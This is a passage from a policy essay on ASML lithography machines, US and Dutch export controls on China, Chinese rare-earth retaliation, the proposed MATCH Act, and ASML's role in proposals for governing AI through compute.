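Bradford and colleagues focus on domestic institutions, presenting their article as a supplement to accounts based on threats and power. They thank both Miller and Newman for interviews or comments. They argue that constitutions, laws and lobbying determine which economic weapons a state uses and how long it can keep using them. The United States can sustain export controls for years because the president has broad authority over them, but it has limited capacity to enforce them. European governments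 make security decisions individually but share a single market without internal borders. Bradford and colleagues note that one member state could therefore undercut another's controls by letting the same goods leave from its own territory. This hardly matters for ASML, since no other European company makes comparable machines.

Farrell and Newman already treat institutions as a condition for weaponizing interdependence, so their disagreement with Bradford and colleagues is smaller than it may seem. But Farrell and Newman mainly ask whether a state can act. Bradford and colleagues better explain why the Netherlands, which could have restricted DUV machines all along, did so only in 2023 and only for some models.

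An older doubt is that cutting a country off may not change what it does. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), which compares today's controls with those that Western allies maintained against the Soviet bloc, contrasts the enthusiasm about chokepoints with scholars' long-standing scepticism about sanctions. Iran could get its banks reconnected by accepting limits on its nuclear programme, but nobody has told China what it would have to do to receive an EUV machine. The refusal is meant to slow China down, so its success depends on how long China takes to find a substitute rather than on whether China gives in, which is the usual test of coercion.

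### Retaliation and rare earths

Farrell and Newman warned in 2019 that states under pressure would try to leave the networks that made them vulnerable, or turn those networks against the states that had exploited them. They already had an example from the chip industry. In 2018 the United States cut the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE off from American suppliers, and the Chinese government began to reconsider its dependence on foreign chips.

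China has since tried to leave ASML's network by developing its own EUV and DUV machines, and it has used intermediaries to hide purchases. It has also retaliated by restricting exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in some chips. It announced export licensing for both on 3 July 2023, three days after the Netherlands published its DUV regulation. In December 2024, it banned their sale to the United States one day after Washington issued new chip controls.

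The most effective retaliation involved rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets. Edward Fishman, a former American sanctions official, writes in *Foreign Affairs* that China refines about 90 percent of the world's supply and is effectively a monopolist. He contrasts this with American tariffs, since the United States buys only about 13 percent of the world's imports and even a country that lost the whole American market could sell elsewhere.

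In April 2025 China began to require licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. Carmakers ran short within weeks, and Ford closed a plant in Chicago for several days. That summer the United States lifted new restrictions on chip-design software and allowed Nvidia to resume sales of an AI chip to China. On 9 October China claimed authority over foreign products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value. This claim closely resembled the American rules on foreign-made goods and would have affected ASML, whose machines contain rare-earth magnets. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met on 30 October, China suspended the October rules, initially for a year, and the United States suspended a recent extension of its trade blacklist.

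These events support the warning about retaliation, with two qualifications. China introduced the April licences in response to tariffs, so they were not simply a reaction to the use of chokepoints. Washington also gave way on software and chips but not on EUV. The prediction that overuse would erode the network has less support so far. Seven years after the first refusal, ASML has no competitor in EUV and more orders than it can fill.

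China's leverage from rare earths works faster than the leverage from ASML's machines, because factories use up rare-earth magnets every day, while a lithography machine lasts for decades. China's leverage will probably not last as long, because other countries know how to refine rare earths and mainly need money, time and a tolerance for pollution.

### Whether shared chokepoints prevent war

If each side can seriously harm the other, both may hold back. Nye has made this argument about cyberattacks. Long before that, the journalist Thomas Friedman, whom Farrell and Newman criticize in *Underground Empire*, similarly claimed that no country would attack a neighbour if their supply chains were so closely linked that an attack would damage its own economy. In the case of chips, people often call this deterrent Taiwan's "silicon shield". Bradford and colleagues cite an estimate that TSMC makes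 70 percent of the chips used in China, a supply China would lose in a war.

The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that dependence can also make war more likely, if a state expects its rival to cut it off. Controls on ASML's machines and on advanced chips give China reason to expect this. They also reduce what it would lose in a war, since it can no longer buy the best chips from Taiwan. Farrell and Newman compare American economic power to a nuclear arsenal and warn that others may think about "striking first or striking back".

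The truce of October 2025 suggests that mutual dependence can restrain a trade conflict, but it is much weaker evidence that such dependence can prevent a war. The American military and the difficulty of an invasion may be enough to explain why China has not attacked Taiwan, even if TSMC and ASML play no part.

### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act would test how far Washington can use ASML without Dutch consent. According to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026), the bill covers immersion DUV machines and support for equipment already in China. Allies would have 150 days to align their controls with those of the United States before it acted alone.

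Supporters of tighter rules argue that the current ones still let China obtain the most useful machines. In October 2025 the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that Chinese companies had bought $38 billion of equipment from the five largest toolmakers in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022, when the broad American controls began. The committee blamed differences between American, Dutch and Japanese rules and recommended restrictions on China as a whole instead of on selected factories. SMIC's 7-nanometre chips support the committee's case because they depend on immersion machines. The $38 billion total is weaker evidence, since much of the equipment makes ordinary chips for cars and appliances.

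The ban on servicing may matter more than the ban on sales. China already has a large stock of immersion machines, which a ban on sales alone would leave in production. Without ASML's parts and engineers, these machines would gradually lose the precision that multiple patterning requires. But Chinese technicians would have a strong incentive to learn to maintain the machines themselves, and ASML would no longer see what happens inside the factories. Nobody outside ASML and its customers can say with much confidence how quickly output would fall.

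IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, most of what the company expects to earn in China this year. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because ASML expects demand to exceed its supply in 2027 and 2028 and so could sell some of the machines elsewhere. It could not, however, replace the income from servicing machines already in China. Before the bill, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, argued that the world needs the older kinds of chips that China makes, and that the American campaign had become more "economically motivated" than a matter of security.

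The Dutch government objects mainly to how the United States would impose the rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, reported on 18 November that the government had told Politico the bill's reach over ASML was unacceptable between partners. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) adds that the government cited both sovereignty and the economic risk to the company. The government also has reason to fear Chinese retaliation. In autumn 2025 it took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, and China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, leaving European carmakers short of parts. The Dutch government suspended its order that November.

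Farrell and Newman considered the loss of allies the most plausible way for the United States to lose its network power. The United States has not lost the Netherlands as an ally, since the Dutch government still refuses to license EUV machines for China and still controls exports of the better DUV models. But it took back authority over two older models in 2024, and it now opposes an American law that would override its decisions.

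The MATCH Act was still a bill at the end of November 2026. Its supporters could try to attach it to the annual defence bill, a common route for export-control measures. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the House had passed its version of that bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. If the MATCH Act does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

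## How far the two accounts influenced export policy and AI compute governance

Saying that the two accounts shaped policy can mean that officials borrowed language from them, used their arguments to defend policies, or made decisions they would not otherwise have made. There is strong evidence that officials borrowed the language, but much weaker evidence that the accounts changed their decisions.

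### Words and reasons

*Chokepoints* (Fishman, 2025), a history of American economic warfare, cites Farrell and Newman's 2019 article for the term "chokepoint effect". In an interview excerpted on Farrell's website, journalist Ezra Klein said that the idea of weaponized interdependence underlay a speech by Canadian prime minister Mark Carney. In *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*, Farrell (2026) writes that governments now generally see the world economy as a contest for chokepoints. He quotes Benschop, an ASML vice-president, who told *The New Yorker*, "When I learned that word, I thought, I don't want to be choked."

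Shared vocabulary is poor evidence of influence. Naval strategists used "chokepoint" for narrow straits long before anyone applied it to chips. "Weaponized interdependence" is more distinctive, but the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, had published essays on weaponizing interdependence in 2016. In its economic security strategy of June 2023, the European Commission listed the "weaponisation of economic dependencies" among four main risks. It could have taken the phrase from those essays or from the theory of weaponized interdependence.

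Governments have mostly given other reasons for the controls. The US Department of Commerce justified its October 2022 rules by saying that China used advanced chips for weapons, military planning and human rights abuses. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such chips instead of staying a couple of generations ahead. In a March 2023 letter, the Dutch trade minister said the controls were meant to keep Dutch goods out of foreign weapons, avoid long-term strategic dependence and preserve Dutch technological leadership. These reasons are consistent with *Chip War*, but officials could have given them without the book.

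The best evidence that officials used Miller's book concerns subsidies. Mak writes in the Politico article *The ‘Chip War’ under Trump* that the book was "required reading" in the Biden administration while officials were carrying out the CHIPS Act, which pays companies to build chip factories in the United States. Biden signed the act two months before the book came out, so the book could have influenced how officials spent the money but not the decision to spend it.

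Outside government, the theory has served as an argument for the export controls. *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that supporters of the controls see them as a prime example of weaponized interdependence, which Farrell and Newman had presented as a danger.

### "A beautiful thing"

The claim that the theory caused decisions rests largely on one quotation. In *Chip War*, Miller describes how the United States cut Huawei off from chips made abroad, and quotes an unnamed former senior official who called weaponized interdependence "a beautiful thing".

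Other writers have drawn stronger conclusions from this than it supports. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* of *Underground Empire* says that Trump administration officials "reportedly became excited at the possibilities for action" when they read Farrell and Newman's work. *‘This is a story of people sleepwalking into power.’* (Adam, 2023) introduces an interview with Farrell and Newman by saying that they meant an article as a warning but the administration used it as a "playbook". Neither piece names a specific official or decision.

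Farrell himself was more careful, writing in an October 2025 newsletter that the quotation suggested their ideas had "played some role" in the administration's thinking, and that the article had "apparently inspired at least one Trump official". He was not flattered, because the article's conclusion had warned that other states would turn networks against the United States, and he thought the official had either not read that part or not considered it important. He added that Miller had clearly understood the warning.

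An official can also adopt a phrase for something he has already done. Christopher Ford, who worked on export controls at the State Department during Trump's first term, describes roughly this in his lecture *Weaponized Interdependence, U.S. Economic Statecraft, and Chinese Grand Strategy* (Ford, 2024). He recalls that he and his colleagues used what they called "chokepoint analysis" long before they heard the term "chokepoint effect" from Farrell and Newman. They looked for technologies that China needed and could not get elsewhere. They left cheaper chips alone because other countries also sold them and because American companies spent the profits on research. They chose chip-design software, which American companies dominated, and Dutch EUV machines, and they began an intense diplomatic campaign in The Hague over the machines.

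Ford also describes something close to the panopticon effect. The government sometimes required licences for sales to a Chinese company simply to find out what the company was buying, since officials otherwise do not see most trade.

Ford's lecture praises the theory and recommends it to policymakers, so he had little reason to play down its influence, though he was speaking several years later and may not have remembered where he first met the idea. The dates also support his account. American officials were trying to stop the EUV sale before the article appeared in summer 2019, and the Dutch licence lapsed that summer, three years before *Chip War* was published.

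*Chip War* probably did not cause the DUV controls either. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress, recommended that Washington, The Hague and Tokyo normally refuse licences to sell China either EUV or immersion DUV machines. Researchers at CSET had made similar proposals in 2020 and early 2021. One of them, Saif Khan, later worked in the Biden White House, as did Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director and a member of the commission. This is a much more direct route from research to policy than anyone has documented for Miller or for Farrell and Newman. Miller had also interviewed officials for his book, so where the book resembles government thinking, he may have learned from them.

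### The 2020 rule against Huawei

The decision most likely to have been influenced by the theory is the May 2020 rule that stopped factories abroad from using American technology to make Huawei's chips. The rule followed the article by about ten months and used American control over a few essential tools as the theory describes. Miller also quotes the official in his chapter on the rule.

Fishman gives a different explanation in a book excerpt published in The Wire China. He begins in April 2019, when Britain decided to let Huawei help build its 5G network. Matt Pottinger, the leading China expert on the National Security Council, wanted to reverse that decision. In May the Commerce Department forbade American companies to supply Huawei without a licence, but this hardly hurt Huawei, because companies in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could still sell to it, as could American chipmakers that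 had moved production abroad. Chipmakers that had invested in American factories lost business.

Commerce officials and lobbyists for the American chip industry, who wanted foreign competitors to face the same limits, then began to discuss pressuring Huawei's suppliers around the world. They settled on the foreign direct product rule, which the government had written in 1959 with missile parts and other sensitive goods in mind. A new version would make TSMC choose between Huawei, which provided about 15 percent of its revenue, and the American tools and software it needed to run its factories. Trump convened the National Security Council in May 2020 to debate the idea. Attorney General William Barr argued most forcefully for it, partly because the FBI had concluded that Huawei equipment near American bases could disrupt communications about nuclear weapons. The Commerce Department issued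 the rule on 15 May, and Britain banned Huawei from its 5G network two months later.

Fishman compares the rule to American sanctions on Iran, which made foreign banks and companies choose between Iran and the United States. Farrell and Newman play no part in his account of the decision. The comparison is partly his own, since the officials he quotes do not say they copied the Iran sanctions, and Fishman, who used to work on sanctions, may be quick to see them as a model. The failure of the first restrictions and the industry's lobbying are harder to dispute, and they explain the new rule well enough without any theory. Farrell and Newman's article may still have given one or more officials a reason to think the rule would work.

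### Chinese readers

Chinese strategists also read Farrell and Newman. In 2021, ChinAI's *Weaponized Interdependence in Chinese cyberstrategy discussions* translated an essay by Xu Xiujun of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences from an influential journal on information security. Xu essentially restates the 2019 article, including its example of SWIFT. He writes that countries that hold central nodes have "oversight powers" and "blocking powers" over others. He concludes that China, unlike Iran, can build its own central nodes, and that breakthroughs in chips, operating systems and other technologies would give it "a powerful deterrent".

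Farrell and Newman had expected threatened states to respond in this way, but Xu's essay does not show that China got the idea from their work. In April 2018 the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* began a series on 35 technologies, including lithography machines, that China could not make for itself. Some months before Xu's essay, in an April 2020 speech published that autumn, Xi Jinping called for making foreign supply chains more dependent on China so that it could deter others from cutting off its supplies.

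Farrell thinks China learned mainly by watching Washington. He describes China's 2025 claim to control foreign products containing Chinese rare earths as a deliberate copy of the foreign direct product rule. He also points out that China demanded detailed company information from licence applicants, much as the Biden administration had pressed TSMC for customer data in 2021.

### ASML in proposals to govern AI

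Compute governance means governing AI by controlling or monitoring the chips and data centres it runs on. The basic argument for it is older than either account. Hwang (2018) observed in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that researchers publish their methods openly, that anyone can download the software and that more and more people know how to use it. But he wrote that hardware is "more centralized, more able to be monitored" and harder to keep out of regulators' reach. His evidence was about chip designers and manufacturers. Nvidia had almost 73 percent of the market for graphics processors, the chips most used for AI, and TSMC had 59 percent of the market for making chips to other companies' designs.

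*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and many co-authors, developed the argument and gave ASML a place in it. They gave four reasons why hardware is easier to govern than data or algorithms:

- Training a leading AI model takes thousands of chips in buildings that use a great deal of electricity, so it is hard to hide.
- A government can keep a chip from someone, whereas an algorithm is very easy to copy.
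- Inspectors can count chips and estimate how much computing they can do.
- Very few companies can make the chips or the equipment needed to produce them, and for EUV machines there is only ASML.

Governments could use these features to learn who is developing powerful AI, direct computing towards useful purposes and enforce rules. Sastry and Heim's group also warned that such powers could threaten privacy and concentrate control, and wanted to limit them to industrial-scale computing.

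Most later proposals deal with chips rather than lithography machines. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences for exporting advanced AI chips to most of the world, but the Trump administration dropped it in May. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced that month, would require exported chips to have a way to confirm their location. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed that governments track AI chips much as they track nuclear material. Later that year, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of AI more capable than humans, drafted a treaty under which inspectors would monitor chip factories and the main supplies they need.

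These proposals depend on ASML indirectly. If only a few factories can make advanced chips, officials can register each chip as it leaves the factory. Anyone who wanted to avoid registration would need another factory, and a competitive one would need EUV machines, which only ASML makes. That makes a secret factory much less likely.

The number of machines also limits the number of chips a country can make. Suppose an EUV machine exposes 200 wafers an hour and runs 80 percent of the time, which is about 1.4 million exposures a year. If each finished wafer needs 20 exposures and holds 60 large AI processors, the machine could make at most about 4.2 million processors a year. An inspector who knew how many machines a country had could calculate the country's limit and reject any production claim above it. But the inspector could not tell from the number of machines whether a factory had made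 AI processors or phone chips.

Farrell takes a much more extreme scenario, written by European researchers, from the *New Yorker* article. In it, the Pentagon comes to regard losing control of ASML's machines as a danger comparable to the spread of nuclear weapons, and Washington tries to impose joint control of the company. This thought experiment shows what could happen if governments took the comparison between chips and nuclear material literally.

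Hwang's paper came out before both accounts, so it could not have cited either. The 2024 argument follows his closely and also resembles CSET's work on supply chains. It seems to draw little on the theory of networks, because it requires only that a good be scarce and hard to make, as ASML's machines clearly are. Miller's book probably made the example familiar to people who would never have read a paper on compute governance.

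### What withholding a machine achieves

A ban on selling lithography machines works slowly. A country might have 100 units of computing power and factories that add 50 a year. New machines would take two years to arrive and reach full production, and would then raise annual output by 25 units each year. The table compares the country's total computing power with and without the new machines, ignoring chips that wear out.

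| End of year | With new machines | Without them | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 150 | none |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | none |
| 3 | 275 | 250 | 9% |
| 4 | 375 | 300 | 20% |
| 5 | 500 | 350 | 30% |

The ban has no effect for two years, after which its effect grows each year. It is therefore useless in an emergency. A government that discovered someone training a dangerous model and wanted to stop it within weeks would need control over the chips or the data centre.

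A ban on machines also does not affect chips that already exist or that a country can buy from factories elsewhere. In 2024 TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart, found a processor made by TSMC in one of Huawei's AI products, although Huawei had been on the American blacklist for five years. A company can also rent computing power in another country without importing any chips, so governments need separate rules for renting. Miller raised this problem when Mak asked him about American chip sales to the Gulf states, saying that the chips might stay there while people who should not have access to them used them remotely.

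Chips made with DUV are another gap. A developer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, as Huawei does in its large AI systems, though this takes more electricity and more work to connect them. The EUV ban thus makes computing scarcer and more expensive in China without putting any particular AI system out of reach. In 2025, Miller told Mak that China's own production was too constrained for it to make many more of the most advanced chips within the next couple of years.

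A ban also cannot separate dangerous uses from harmless ones, because the same machine prints chips for medical scanners and for training AI. People who want to slow China down in general may not mind, but this is a serious drawback for anyone who mainly wants AI developers to follow safety rules.

### How long the leverage can last

Compute governance works only while few companies can make the necessary hardware and AI needs a lot of it. Hwang warned that researchers might find ways to train AI with fewer examples and less computing, and that worry about access to hardware could itself encourage them to look. The same worry gives Chinese toolmakers an incentive to replace ASML.

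In a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues, overly strict controls can backfire. An example with invented numbers shows one way this could happen. Suppose unrestricted access to foreign machines is worth 100 to a country and developing its own would cost 30. If controls reduce the value of its access to 80, its own machines would gain it only 20, less than the cost of developing them, so it keeps buying. If controls reduce the value to 50, its own machines would gain it 50, so it starts to develop them. Once it succeeds, the supplier loses its sales to that country and its leverage over it.

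American officials have applied this reasoning to chips. In July 2025, Lutnick said the United States should sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the Nvidia chips on offer. A country that knows why it is being offered a product may decide to develop its own anyway, in which case milder controls restrict less without creating the dependence they were meant to create.

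The example also assumes that the country can build the machine for a known price. Gilli and colleagues disagree in the case of EUV because they think money cannot quickly buy the experience that ASML and its suppliers have built up. China was also trying to replace foreign chip technology well before the Dutch refusal. If it would have spent the money anyway, stricter controls have a smaller downside than in the model.

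The reply is weaker for DUV, where China is closer to having its own machines. Chiu (2026) writes in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* that China's new immersion machines are not yet ready for production but are improving faster because foreign companies still service equipment in Chinese factories. He thinks Washington could respond under its existing rules, without a new law such as the MATCH Act.

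Export controls also tend to grow. *Hard Then, Harder Now* found that the Western controls on trade with the Soviet bloc expanded, which weakened enforcement and encouraged member countries to defect. The controls on ASML have expanded similarly, from EUV to newer DUV machines, then to older ones and now perhaps to servicing. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in China's state-run *Global Times* that cites Reuters, reports that the Dutch trade minister told parliament on 26 November that he was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the MATCH Act. The Dutch government would consider countermeasures if the act passed.

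Defenders of compute governance can accept that the leverage is temporary. If the next several years matter most for AI safety, a delay of five or ten years could help a great deal, provided governments use it to agree on rules and ways to check compliance. Farrell's recent work with Newman and the political scientist Yeling Tan suggests why such an agreement may be difficult. In Farrell's summary, when one country builds up its chokepoints, others feel threatened and do the same, until everyone is less safe. A treaty on AI chips would need China's cooperation, and China has less reason to trust an inspection system that depends on ASML if it has known the company mainly as a means of holding China back.
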